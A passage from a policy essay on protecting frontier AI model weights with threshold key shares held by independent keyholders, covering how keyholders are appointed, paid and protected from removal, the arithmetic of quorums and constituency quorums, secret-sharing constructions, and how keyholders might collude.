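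A key share would give an evaluator more bargaining power. A company that shuts an evaluator out now loses little except some goodwill. If the company needed the evaluator's approval to export a model or remove its safeguards, shutting the evaluator out would also prevent the company from doing either. The evaluator would keep this advantage only as long as the company couldn't give the share to someone else.

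### Changing who pays and who chooses

Reformers have proposed several ways to make checkers less dependent on the clients they check. The Gujarat experiment tested outside assignment, a central payment pool and a fixed fee together with re-checks and pay for accuracy. A company that adopted a fixed fee but still chose its own custodians therefore could not cite the experiment as evidence that its scheme would work.

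With a pooled fund, no custodian's income would depend on pleasing one company. If five custodians cost $4 million a year each, the six companies that signed the accord could cover the bill for about $3.3 million each. But the companies might jointly control the fund and all prefer lenient custodians, or one might stop contributing after a custodian refuses its request. Paying several years' contributions in advance would reduce the second risk. The Gujarat researchers raised the money for their pool themselves, so they did not test a pool financed by the inspected companies.

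If a third party assigns the custodian or auditor, the company can't choose a lenient one. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, enough for a lottery, but only a handful of organisations can judge a request for frontier model weights. An outside body could still choose from a short list. The company could object to a candidate that worked for a competitor, but it couldn't name the replacement.

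A fee fixed for several years would prevent the company from cutting a custodian's pay after a refusal. The fee should be the same whether the custodian approves or refuses, and shouldn't depend on the number of requests, since a custodian paid per request would want the company to keep sending them. It must also cover the cost of the work, or custodians may approve requests without investigating them. The flat fees tested in Gujarat covered one year's audit at a time, not several years.

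Rotation, which replaces a checker after a set period, looks weaker. Every plant in Gujarat was already subject to the three-year limit, but false reports were still common, presumably because the plant also chose the next auditor. Three former heads of the American securities regulator supported compulsory rotation of auditors before the 2002 reforms, but Congress didn't adopt it. Rotating custodians also adds a security risk, because a departing custodian could secretly keep a copy of its share. The company would therefore need to encrypt the weights again under a new key and destroy the copies encrypted under the old one.

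A ban on other business with the client addresses a conflict that the Gujarat experiment did not examine. If a firm earned $2 million a year for holding a key share and $50 million for consulting, refusing the client would put $52 million at risk, and a generous fixed fee would hardly matter. American law restricts the other services that accountants may sell to companies they audit. For custodians, the ban should also cover selling the whole business to the client. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but a custodian's owners who hoped for such an offer would risk losing far more than their annual fee by refusing the client.

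## Appointing keyholders and protecting them from removal

Banning a custodian from conflicting business does little to protect its independence if the AI company can replace it as soon as it refuses a request. The same is true of directors, trustees and employees, so any scheme needs rules for appointing and removing keyholders. Congress has used most of the available safeguards to try to insulate some American agencies from the president, but presidents have found ways around many of them.

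### Nomination and confirmation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair business practices. Under its founding design, described in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the president appoints five commissioners to staggered seven-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party.

Requiring a second body to confirm appointments makes it harder for a leader to appoint an obvious crony. But senators can only reject a nominee, so a president can keep proposing like-minded people until one is confirmed. Confirmation is also a weak check when the president's party controls the Senate. It would be similarly weak if a company's directors confirmed the chief executive's nominees, because chief executives help choose many directors.

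The party limit also has a gap, because it stops one party from taking more than three seats but doesn't require anyone to fill the others. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, which left only Republicans.

A leader has less control over appointments when an outside body nominates the candidates. Since 1940, Missouri's governor has received three names for each vacancy on the state's highest court from a commission of lawyers, laypeople and a judge. If the governor doesn't choose one within 60 days, the commission does. The governor can pick the most congenial of the three but can't appoint a friend whom the commission left out.

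A leader can evade this rule by taking over the nominating body. Florida's governor used to appoint three of the nine members of each judicial nominating commission. A 2001 law let the governor appoint all nine, four of them from lists supplied by the state bar. If an AI company uses a nominating committee for keyholders, its leaders should have no say in who sits on it.

### Terms, and how long capture takes

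Whoever controls reappointment has leverage over an office-holder, as with Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms. A single long term removes that leverage. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, but someone who joins partway through a term can be reappointed. Lisa Cook became a governor in 2022 in a seat with less than two years left, and needed President Biden to appoint her again in 2023 to stay on. A keyholder in that position would have a reason to avoid refusing requests early on. A company could forbid reappointment in these cases, although few good candidates would want a seat for only 18 months.

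Leaders can also offer a keyholder a well-paid job, to create a vacancy or to reward compliance near the end of a term. Barring keyholders from working for the company for two years after they leave the role would make both harder.

Staggered terms limit how quickly a leader who fills every vacancy can replace a panel's members. If n members each serve T years and their terms are evenly spaced, one seat opens every T/n years. The leader will have k appointees after at most k × T/n years. The table shows a seven-member panel under a leader who takes over just after someone else fills a seat, assuming nobody leaves early.

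| Leader's appointees | With 14-year terms | With 7-year terms | Approvals they can give alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 2 | Year 1 | None |
| 2 | Year 4 | Year 2 | None |
| 3 | Year 6 | Year 3 | None |
| 4 | Year 8 | Year 4 | Enough for a 4-of-7 quorum |
| 5 | Year 10 | Year 5 | Enough for a 5-of-7 quorum |
| 7 | Year 14 | Year 7 | Enough for any quorum |

Sam Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. In the seven years since, a leader who filled every vacancy could have replaced every member of a panel with seven-year terms, or three members of a panel with 14-year terms.

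Early departures shorten these times. With 14-year terms, a leader can have four appointees by year 4 if two members resign from seats that aren't due to open by then. Trump filled four of the Fed's seven seats during his first presidency, when only two terms expired on schedule.

Appointees may still act against the wishes of the person who chose them. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports that the Fed raised interest rates in September 2026, although Trump wanted lower rates and had appointed its chair, Kevin Warsh, that year. But Warsh has only one vote, so the decision is weak evidence of how a panel made up entirely of Trump's appointees would behave.

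A leader who can change the size of the panel doesn't need to wait for vacancies. Adding four loyal keyholders to a 4-of-7 scheme would make it 4-of-11, and those four could then meet the threshold by themselves. The leader could also abolish seats, as Congress did in 1802 when it eliminated 16 federal judgeships it had created the year before, even though federal judges normally hold office for life. The number of seats and the quorum therefore need as much protection as the keyholders themselves. For example, changing either could require the existing keyholders' consent.

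### Empty seats and temporary replacements

Removing one member can leave a board unable to act. When Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, only two remained, one fewer than the board needed to decide cases. It couldn't issue decisions for most of that year.

An empty keyholder seat would at first make it harder for leadership to get requests approved, since fewer people could approve them. But if leaders control nominations, they could leave several seats empty, wait until an urgent repair to a model fails to get approval, and use that to justify bypassing the keyholders.

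An FTC commissioner whose term has ended can stay until a successor arrives. This keeps the seat full, but the president can end the commissioner's stay at any time by getting a successor confirmed. For many other federal posts, though not seats on commissions like the FTC, the president can install an acting official without Senate approval. A keyholder scheme could avoid both arrangements by vetting a deputy for each seat in advance. The deputy would take over automatically for a few months, and if the usual appointing body missed its deadline, a named substitute would fill the seat.

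### Pay and running costs

Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will." For this reason, the US Constitution bars Congress from cutting a sitting federal judge's salary. A leader who can't cut a keyholder's pay might still take away the keyholder's technical adviser or refuse to pay for a lawyer.

Congress also doesn't control the Fed's budget. Similarly, a company that sets aside keyholders' pay in an account it doesn't control could add money for advisers and legal costs. A keyholder who must pay to fight a dismissal may resign even with a strong case, and these disputes can be long. Cook's dispute with the president has lasted more than a year.

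### Removal for cause, from 1935 to 2026

Under for-cause removal, an office-holder can lose the post only for stated reasons. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), those reasons were "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt wanted his own people running the commission and asked William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, to resign. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt dismissed him without alleging any of these grounds.

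Humphrey died the next year without getting his seat back, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Congress could protect FTC commissioners because their duties were mainly quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative, not executive. The ruling entitled his estate to the money.

Courts at first applied this decision broadly to other boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, but the Supreme Court later narrowed it. CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports that members of more than two dozen agencies had similar protection.

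In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several of these bodies, including the labour board, the Merit Systems Protection Board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. He also dismissed the two FTC Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in a lower court, but the Supreme Court suspended that ruling while it considered the case.

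In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the people exercising it. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, so it exercises executive power. The dissenting justices argued that the Constitution contains no general rule letting presidents dismiss officials at will, and that Congress and the public had long relied on agencies' independence.

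On the same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to leave Cook in office. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over alleged false statements on mortgage applications, which she denies. No president had previously tried to fire a Fed governor in the bank's 111-year history. The ruling allows her to stay while her lawsuit over the removal continues, because the government had not explained its evidence to her, given her a way to respond or set a deadline for her response.

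The justices also said that cause must meet a substantial threshold, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Otherwise, any alleged misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would vote with that in mind. But the ruling didn't fully define "cause", and Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out that this left Trump free to try again.

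He did so in October, when he appointed a committee to investigate Cook and hold a closed hearing. Its members are his economic policy assistant, the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the acting head of the government's ethics office, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). The committee postponed the hearing to 14 December. In CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*, her lawyer says she has no legal obligation to attend. The administration can argue that the hearing gives her the chance to respond that the justices required. But the president chose the people who will hear her, so a company that adopts for-cause removal should also specify who decides whether there is cause.

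Cook kept her vote while the courts considered her case, but Slaughter lost hers. A keyholder who wins reinstatement after a year can't recall a copy of the weights that someone made in the first week after the removal. A keyholder should therefore stay in place until the decision on their removal is final, unless a neutral body orders a suspension.

### What these rulings mean for a private company

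*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the president's constitutional power over people who carry out federal law. It doesn't prevent a company from promising keyholders that it will remove them only for cause. The Supreme Court noted that some bodies chartered by Congress, such as the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, have no executive power.

A company's promises to protect keyholders from removal depend on corporate law and contracts. In Delaware, stockholders with a majority of votes can normally dismiss a director without giving a reason. If the company divides its board into classes elected in different years, stockholders can dismiss directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. But Delaware allows at most three classes, so a controlling stockholder can usually replace a majority of directors over two annual meetings. Longer protection would require a separate keyholder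 agreement or a charter provision that the controlling stockholder can't repeal alone.

The ruling matters more if the government is to hold a share. Suppose Congress created a federal commission whose approval AI companies needed before exporting a model. Its members would probably exercise executive power, so the president could dismiss them at will and would in practice control their key share. The exception for the Fed wouldn't help, because the justices based it on the special history of central banking since the 1790s. A state agency might be more secure from the president, since the ruling doesn't govern how states organise their own governments, but a governor might control it.

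### Central bank governors who left early

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries on matters such as the governor's term, the rules for dismissal and who settles disputes with the government. To compare legal protection with practice, they also counted how often governors changed between 1950 and 1989.

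Stronger legal independence for central banks was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where frequent changes of central bank governor were associated with higher inflation. Argentina had the highest turnover, at 0.93 governors a year. Argentine law gave governors a four-year term, but by custom they resigned when the government changed, and sometimes when only the finance minister changed.

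Later studies question whether turnover causes inflation. In 2001 Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan found that the link in developing countries depended on a few cases of extremely high inflation. Using data on 137 countries, Axel Dreher, Sturm and de Haan reported in 2008 that high inflation makes a governor more likely to lose the job. So some of the turnover may be a response to bad results. Either way, the gap between Argentina's law and its practice is clear, because the legal term was four years and a new governor took office almost every year.

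Low turnover is harder to interpret because, as Cukierman and colleagues acknowledged, a central bank governor might last for decades by doing whatever the government wants. A company could publish how long its keyholders serve and why they leave, and repeated early departures would be a warning sign. Long service would prove little unless the company also disclosed how often keyholders had refused requests and what happened to those who did.

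### The independent managers at General Growth Properties

The closest private precedent is General Growth Properties (GGP), which was one of the largest mall owners in the United States. It held many of its malls through separate subsidiaries, each with its own mortgage. Lenders wanted to prevent trouble at the parent company from putting a healthy mall into bankruptcy, where a court could delay their payments. The subsidiaries' governing documents therefore required independent managers, who had to consent before a subsidiary could file for bankruptcy. Many of these managers came from a firm that supplies them for a fee.

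By early 2009 the credit crisis had made it nearly impossible for GGP to refinance its debts. Shortly before it filed for bankruptcy on 16 April, it replaced the independent managers at many subsidiaries with people with more experience in property and restructuring. The new managers agreed to the filing. The former managers learned of their dismissal only after it had happened.

Several lenders asked the bankruptcy court to dismiss the subsidiaries' cases, arguing that GGP had acted in bad faith. Judge Allan Gropper refused in August 2009. GGP had replaced the managers secretly, but nothing in the documents prevented it from doing so. He accepted that such a large decision called for experienced people. He also held that the managers' role had never been simply to vote against bankruptcy on the lenders' behalf. Under Delaware law, managers of a solvent company had to consider its owners'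 interests too, so the original managers might also have consented to the filings.

Lenders then tightened their contracts. Newer loan agreements commonly let the owner remove an independent manager only for cause, and only after giving the lender several days' notice and evidence that the replacement is qualified. The replacement must often come from an approved professional firm. Many agreements also require the managers to consider only the interests of the subsidiary and its creditors when they vote on bankruptcy, as far as the law allows.

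These terms address the two weaknesses that GGP used. The notice period gives a lender time to go to court before a new manager votes, and the narrower duty makes it harder for the manager to justify a bankruptcy filing that mainly helps the parent. Keyholders would need a notice period and a written statement of what they must protect.

It would be harder for a company to replace a keyholder quietly than it was for GGP to replace its managers. The managers' power to consent was purely legal and passed to their successors at once, whereas a dismissed keyholder still holds the share and the successor has none. If the system creates a new share only with the current quorum's approval, the company can't complete a replacement without telling the other keyholders. They could refuse to admit a successor they disliked, so their agreement should let them object only on the grounds that the appointment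 broke the rules, and should require any objection to go to an outside arbitrator with a short deadline.

### Answering for a refusal

The Supreme Court's main argument against protected commissioners was that voters can't hold a president responsible for officials whom the president can't dismiss. Similarly, if a keyholder blocks an urgent repair out of vanity or carelessness, customers and staff suffer the consequences, while that keyholder may have years left in the post. The Court also warned that agencies insulated from the president often become more subservient to Congress, and keyholders protected from a chief executive might likewise defer to whoever nominated them.

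But keyholders have much less power than the FTC. They can't make rules, impose penalties or start a project, and one keyholder's refusal normally doesn't block a request if enough others approve it. They should still answer to somebody other than the person whose requests they judge.

For urgent problems, a neutral panel could suspend a keyholder for up to 30 days. The panel might consist of three retired judges chosen by an arbitration institution, with fees that don't depend on the result. The company would have to present evidence of a problem such as bribery, a leaked key share or incapacity, and the keyholder could reply. The panel could not suspend a keyholder for refusing a request. The keyholder's deputy would serve during the suspension, so the number of approvals required would stay the same.

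Keyholders should also write down their reasons for each refusal, and the panel should do the same for each suspension. The company could publish both after a delay, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A careless keyholder would then have to defend a poor decision in public, and leaders would find it harder to disguise a dispute over one request as a complaint about someone's conduct. Publication won't help much if the omitted details explain the decision, so the panel should see the full version.

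Only the constituency that appointed a keyholder should be able to remove them permanently, by a two-thirds vote after the panel has found cause. Employees, for example, would vote on an employee keyholder, and trustees on one of their own. Requiring the panel's finding first would protect a keyholder whose constituency sided with the chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. A constituency might still keep an incompetent friend in office until the term ended, but a single seven-year term limits that harm better than a 14-year one.

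### Giving leadership a limited choice

Leaders reasonably want some say in selection because they know which skills the work requires and will have to reach keyholders at short notice for years. The Missouri method gives them a say without letting them propose their own candidates. For each vacancy, an outside committee would publish three names, and leadership would have 30 days to choose one before the choice passed to the committee. A second body, such as the company's mission trustees, would then check the chosen person for conflicts of interest. The keyholder would serve one seven-year term on fixed pay and could be removed only by the procedure above.

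Leadership could still make the panel more lenient over time by always choosing the most lenient name on each list. If candidates' strictness were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a random choice would average 50, but the most lenient of three would average 25. A company with a 4-of-7 quorum could therefore let leadership choose from the lists for three seats and have the committee fill the other four. Even if all three of leadership's choices were compliant, any access to the weights would need approval from at least one keyholder whom leadership had no part in choosing.

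## How many keyholders, and from which groups

When leadership chooses three members of a 4-of-7 panel, the remaining protection depends on how likely the other four are to give in. Nobody has measured this for model weights, but assumed figures can show which features of a panel matter most.

### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose each of n keyholders would approve a wrongful request with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least t of them approve is

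P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = t to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. Take a 4-of-7 quorum and a 10% chance that each keyholder yields. There are 35 possible groups of four, and the chance that one particular group approves while the other three people refuse is 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, or 0.00729%. Together the 35 groups contribute 0.255%, and the cases in which five or more people approve bring the total to about 0.27%. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, does the same sum for panels that guard cryptocurrency networks.

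The formula also gives the chance that enough keyholders answer a legitimate request in time, with p now as each one's chance of answering. If p is 90%, the chance that at least four of seven answer is 99.7%. A higher quorum makes wrongful access rarer but delays more common. With the same individual probabilities, a 6-of-8 panel would wrongly approve a request 0.002% of the time, but too few members would be available 3.8% of the time.

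These figures assume that leadership has no allies on the panel. If it already has three, it needs only one of the other four to yield, and the chance of that is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). Requiring five approvals would cut the chance to about 5%, and requiring six would cut it to 0.4%. A company that lets leadership choose three of seven keyholders should therefore require at least five approvals, even though at least five of the seven would answer only 97.4% of the time.

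Keyholders who are able to answer a request may also leave the work to others. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (Desmedt and Slinko, 2019) models a group in which everyone benefits if a request succeeds, but only those who take part spend time and take on responsibility. In the main stable outcomes, either exactly enough people take part or nobody does. A rota that names who must answer first would help to avoid the outcome in which nobody takes part.

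### When keyholders fail together

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that keyholders decide independently. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a common cause makes all of them approve. The chance of wrongful access under a 4-of-7 quorum then rises from 0.27% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0027, or about 5.3%. Requiring 7 of 13 keyholders instead lowers the total only to 5.0%. Keeping the 4-of-7 quorum but halving the chance of the common cause lowers it to 2.8%.

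Buterin mentions collusion, coercion and a hack that works on every keyholder. Keyholders might also fail together because they use the same signing software, depend on the same donor or believe the same false explanation from the company. In 2022, thieves who broke into one company obtained four of the five keys they needed to rob the Ronin cryptocurrency network.

Panels that look independent may rely on very few real checks. Several networks built on top of Ethereum have security councils, whose members must jointly sign changes to the code that controls users' money. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026), an assessment by a group that monitors these networks, reports that in most councils at least one person seems to check each proposal in some depth. L2BEAT considers this quite effective, and no council it has observed has lost its keys to hackers. But if the other members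 rely on that person, their signatures may not add any independent judgement.

Before adding keyholders, a company could list each current keyholder's employer, income sources, equipment and information sources. If five of seven have the same employer or share any other item on the list, replacing some of them would help more than recruiting an eighth.

### Approval from every constituency

Cryptocurrency networks partly address this problem by requiring outsiders on their councils. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* requires at least eight members and a 75% quorum for its middle security rating. People outside the operator must also hold enough seats to block a decision, according to the documentation of Base, a network run by the exchange Coinbase. On an eight-member council, six must agree, so three outsiders can block a decision. But if the operator controls the other five seats, it needs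 only one outsider to yield. If each outsider independently has a 10% chance of yielding, the chance that at least one does is 27%. Base appointed 11 independent members alongside Coinbase.

A constituency quorum goes further by requiring approval from each of several groups. For example, a panel of three outside directors, three employees and three outside custodians could require two approvals from each group instead of any six.

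Suppose leadership fully controls the directors, and each of the other six people has a 10% chance of yielding. On the first panel, leadership needs three of those six, and the chance of getting them is 1.6%. On the second, it needs two of the three employees and two of the three custodians. The chance is 2.8% for each group, so the chance of getting both is 2.8% × 2.8%, or about 0.08%. The next table varies whom leadership controls and keeps everything else the same.

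| Keyholders leadership controls | Wrongful access, any 6 of 9 | Wrongful access, 2 of 3 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006% | 0.002% |
| One whole group | 1.6% | 0.08% |
| One person in each group | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Two whole groups | 100% | 2.8% |

These are illustrations, not estimates. They suggest that a constituency quorum helps most when leadership's influence is concentrated in one or two groups, and much less when leadership has one ally in each group.

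The groups should therefore depend on different people. Anthropic's trustees appoint most of its directors, so counting trustees and directors as separate groups would overstate their independence. OpenAI's two boards share members, so they are even less independent. A useful test is whether one person or body could replace, pay or misinform most members of two groups. Outside directors or trustees, employees drawn by lot and outside custodians pass this test fairly well, though all of them may rely on the company for information.

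### Each constituency adds a veto

The stricter rule also blocks more legitimate requests. If each keyholder answers 90% of the time, at least six of the nine will answer 99.2% of the time, but at least two from every group will answer only 91.8% of the time. The failure rate therefore rises from about one request in 120 to one in 12. The gap widens if one group is less responsive. If custodians answered only 70% of the time and everyone else 90%, enough keyholders would answer 95.8% of the time under the six-of-nine rule and 74.1% under the stricter rule.

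Deliberate obstruction also becomes easier. It takes four refusals to block a panel that accepts any six approvals, but two members of one constituency can block the other panel. L2BEAT's *Stages update* warns that someone could bribe a blocking minority on a council with a 75% quorum. A rival might similarly pay two keyholders to delay an urgent repair.

Adding a fourth group of three would reduce availability from 91.8% to 89.3%. If one group were captured, the fourth group would lower the chance of wrongful access from 0.08% to 0.002%, but that reduction would hardly matter compared with a 5% chance that all the keyholders yield for the same reason.

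The European Union has also had to decide how many separate tests a decision should pass. The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* explains that most EU laws need the support of at least 55% of member states (now 15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the population. This prevents a few large countries or many small ones from passing laws alone. Until the Lisbon Treaty changed the system, there were three tests: a majority of states, 62% of the population and 74% of a set of weighted votes. LSE's *The Lisbon Treaty's changes to Council voting rules* (2014) calls that system complex, opaque and inefficient, partly because of the weights.

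The current rules also limit vetoes by large countries. If fewer than four states oppose a law, it passes even if its supporters represent less than 65% of the population. Keyholders could have a similar exception, under which any seven approvals would also be enough. The nine-person panel could then act 96.1% of the time instead of 91.8%. With one group captured, the chance of wrongful access would rise only from 0.08% to 0.13%. But if leadership controlled two groups, it would need just one of the remaining three keyholders, and the chance of wrongful access would rise from 2.8% to 27%. The exception therefore makes sense only for a company confident that leadership can't capture two groups.

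EU governments negotiate in public view over laws they can later repeal, so their voting rules are weak evidence of how keyholders would behave. Some Ethereum networks are a closer comparison because they control cryptographic keys with a quorum that must include particular groups. According to L2BEAT, code changes at Optimism need approval from ten of 13 council members and from the separate Optimism Foundation. Celo requires approval from six of eight council members and from cLabs, the company that develops it.

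### Building the rule into the key shares

Shamir's scheme treats every keyholder alike, but a company can build a constituency quorum by splitting the key into one share for each constituency and then splitting each share among that constituency's members. *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (Schillinger and Schindelhauer, 2019) describes this method.

Suppose the key is 17 and a computer does its arithmetic modulo 101. It picks two random numbers, say 40 for the directors and 71 for the employees. The custodians get 7, because 40 + 71 + 7 = 118, which leaves 17 after subtracting 101. The computer uses Shamir's method to split each group's number among its three members so that any two can recover it. All the directors and employees together can find 40 and 71, but without the custodians' number every key is still possible.

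Cryptographers call the full list of groups that can recover a key its access structure. A company might want a minimum from each constituency and also a larger total, such as one from each and six overall. In symbols, a set A of approving keyholders qualifies if

|A ∩ Gᵢ| ≥ tᵢ for every constituency Gᵢ, and |A| ≥ t,

where tᵢ is the minimum for that constituency and t is the total. One simple method is to split the key into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. The computer protects one with the group minimums and the other with the total, and gives every keyholder a share of each.

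Cryptographers have tried to achieve this with a single share per person, sometimes unsuccessfully. In *Cryptanalysis of a Class of Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026) broke one such scheme, which other researchers had presented that year. Besides issuing private shares, the scheme published correction values, and its security analysis missed that any t keyholders could use these values to recover the key, even if nobody from one of the constituencies had approved. A second share takes up only about 32 more bytes, so a company would gain almost nothing by risking a new scheme to avoid it.

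More complicated rules are possible, but some need many shares. Schillinger and Schindelhauer describe an eight-person vault that needs 48 shares under one general method and eight under theirs. They also describe weighted schemes, including one in which a company's owner has enough weight to open the vault alone. Keyholders should check whether any one person holds enough shares to meet the quorum, because if so, even a panel of nine offers no protection.

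Key shares can't enforce a rule such as "approved unless the head of safety objects", because people with enough shares to recover a key can do so even if someone else objects. An objection can block them only if the objector holds a share they need, or if the hardware imposes a waiting period and accepts objections during it.

Whoever creates the shares could also keep the original key. *Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) explains that a trusted dealer can create the shares, or the keyholders can generate them jointly, which is safer but more complex. With threshold cryptography, the keyholders can use their shares to sign or decrypt without assembling the private key. For example, they could jointly sign an approval for one program on one machine, and the hardware would check the signature before unlocking the weights.

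### Different quorums for different requests

A single quorum for every request would be too strict for routine work or too lax for exporting a model. Council of the European Union's *Voting system* describes a simple majority for procedural decisions, a qualified majority for most laws and unanimity for a few sensitive subjects. A nine-person panel for model weights could use rules like these:

| Request | Approval needed | Other condition |
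|---|---|---|
| Change the quorum or the panel | Two from each constituency | A delay of at least 30 days |
| Copy usable weights elsewhere | Two from each constituency | A delay of several days |
| Retrain the model or remove its safeguards | Two from each constituency | Approved machines only, and permission expires |
| Serve a new version to customers | Any six, once per version | Limits on data leaving the machines |
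| Pause a model or restore an approved version | The company or any one keyholder | A pause expires unless a quorum extends it |

Copying the weights should be subject to the strictest controls because nobody can recall a copy. Removing safeguards inside the company is easier to reverse, but leaders would probably need to do it to misuse a model. Safety researchers often need access to models without safeguards, so keyholders could approve a defined set of experiments for a month instead of judging each one.

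Routine service needs a standing approval from the keyholders. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that training large models involves many teams, which gives many people access to the weights. It recommends limiting access to those who need it, for as long as they need it. Keyholders could approve the program that runs the model and leave the company to manage staff access within those limits.

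The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to defend models against the most capable states, says that current AI chips can't prevent someone from combining individually authorised operations to extract data. Limits on how much data leaves the machines should therefore apply to the total across all requests.

The draft standard calls for two people to approve operations on protected weights, one of them with the standard's highest clearance. It quotes American government guidance that organisations should consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. Security councils also struggle to respond immediately. L2BEAT found that the council at Arbitrum, which needs nine of 12 signatures, usually takes at least 24 hours to act because its members check proposals carefully. L2BEAT also warns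 that an attacker could create an emergency to rush a council into approving something malicious.

Some networks have therefore made it easier to stop a system than to change it. Scroll needed nine of 12 council members to approve an upgrade but only three to approve a pause. At Taiko, seven of nine members can make an emergency change immediately, while five can approve an ordinary change, which token holders can veto during a waiting period. Buterin suggests letting any single member delay withdrawals for a week or two, so the others have time to act.

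L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* points out that if lifting a pause takes a large majority, a minority can keep the system frozen. It accepts automatic expiry as a remedy. For model weights, one keyholder's pause might last 48 hours, and that keyholder should not be able to renew it alone.

Changes to the panel need the longest delay. Scroll's developers later dissolved its council on their own, and L2BEAT argued that the usual seven-day delay was too short for this and that 30 days would have been better. Removing unreachable keyholders can weaken a panel more gradually. A guide from the security firm OpenZeppelin, by Lewellen and a co-author, describes a mechanism at Optimism that removes inactive members while keeping the quorum at 75%. If an eight-member panel with that rule lost two members, the approvals needed would fall from six to five. Replacing the lost members with vetted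 deputies would keep the requirement at six.

A company that wants different quorums for different actions needs separate keys, or hardware that checks which action the keyholders have approved. If it split the same decryption key in several ways, any group that met the lowest quorum could use the key for everything. The hardware should classify a request by its technical effect, such as whether a copy leaves the approved machines. Otherwise leaders could describe an export as maintenance and need only the lower quorum.

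The number of approvals required could also depend on who makes the request. The Council of the European Union requires approval from 72% of member states, instead of 55%, when a proposal doesn't come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. A company could require an extra approval for any request from its chief executive, although the chief executive could avoid this by asking a subordinate to submit the request.

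### Whether leadership should hold a required share

Cryptographers can split a key so that every unlocking requires one particular share. The company's leadership might reasonably ask for that share, because the company is legally responsible for what happens to its models and because outside keyholders could not then unlock the encrypted file for a thief who had stolen it.

But a required share would restrain leadership's opponents more than leadership, since leaders would always approve their own requests. The share also must not count towards the quorum, because a 4-of-7 panel that always includes the chief executive becomes a 3-of-6 panel when the chief executive wants access. If each of the other six members has a 10% chance of yielding, the chance that at least three yield is 1.6%, about six times the figure for an independent 4-of-7 panel.

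A required share could also let leaders block outside inspectors or hold on to power after dismissal. If Sam Altman had personally held one when OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023, he would have controlled whether his interim successors could unlock the models. A company that wants a required share should attach it to its security office, let the board reassign it, and not require it for pauses or court-ordered inspections.

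Most companies probably don't need to hold a required share, meaning one without which the weights can't be decrypted. The encrypted weights sit on machines that the company owns or rents, so outside keyholders normally can't use the model without the company's cooperation. A required share adds protection only if somebody steals the encrypted file.

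## Collusion among keyholders

A quorum protects model weights only as long as keyholders follow the official procedure for using their shares. Keyholders collude when enough of them secretly combine their shares to give access that the rules don't allow. Since the company has the encrypted file, the most likely conspiracy includes someone at the company, possibly the chief executive.

### Rebuilding the key in private

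In plain secret sharing, a share is a number, which its holder can copy or read out over the phone. Suppose any two of three people can recover a key. If two of them swap shares in private, both learn the key and the third does not, as Desmedt and Slinko point out. The calculation takes an instant on any laptop and leaves no record on the company's systems. The swap doesn't change the shares, so inspecting them afterwards won't reveal it.

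Conspirators have trouble trusting one another. If a secret is worth more when fewer people know it, each of them would rather receive shares than give them away. Desmedt and Slinko show that when people with this preference must reveal their shares in turn, nobody wants to make the last disclosure, because it gives the secret to someone else and brings the discloser nothing. A chief executive can avoid this problem by buying each share separately, because the keyholders then needn't trust one another or even know who else has sold.

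### Bribes, shared convictions and borrowed shares

Leadership could bribe a keyholder without cash, for example by giving the keyholder's spouse a well-paid job or donating to the keyholder's charity. Either can be lawful in itself, so an investigator would have to connect it to a particular approval.

Keyholders may also break the rules out of conviction, without being paid. If four of seven believed that a rival was about to overtake the company and that the approval procedure was too slow, they might give the chief executive the key. Four who thought that powerful models should be public might help an employee publish one. Financial checks would not detect either kind of collusion.

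One party may also control several shares that appear to belong to different people. If this nominal separation hides enough shares, that party can act without conspiring with anyone.

### The Ronin theft

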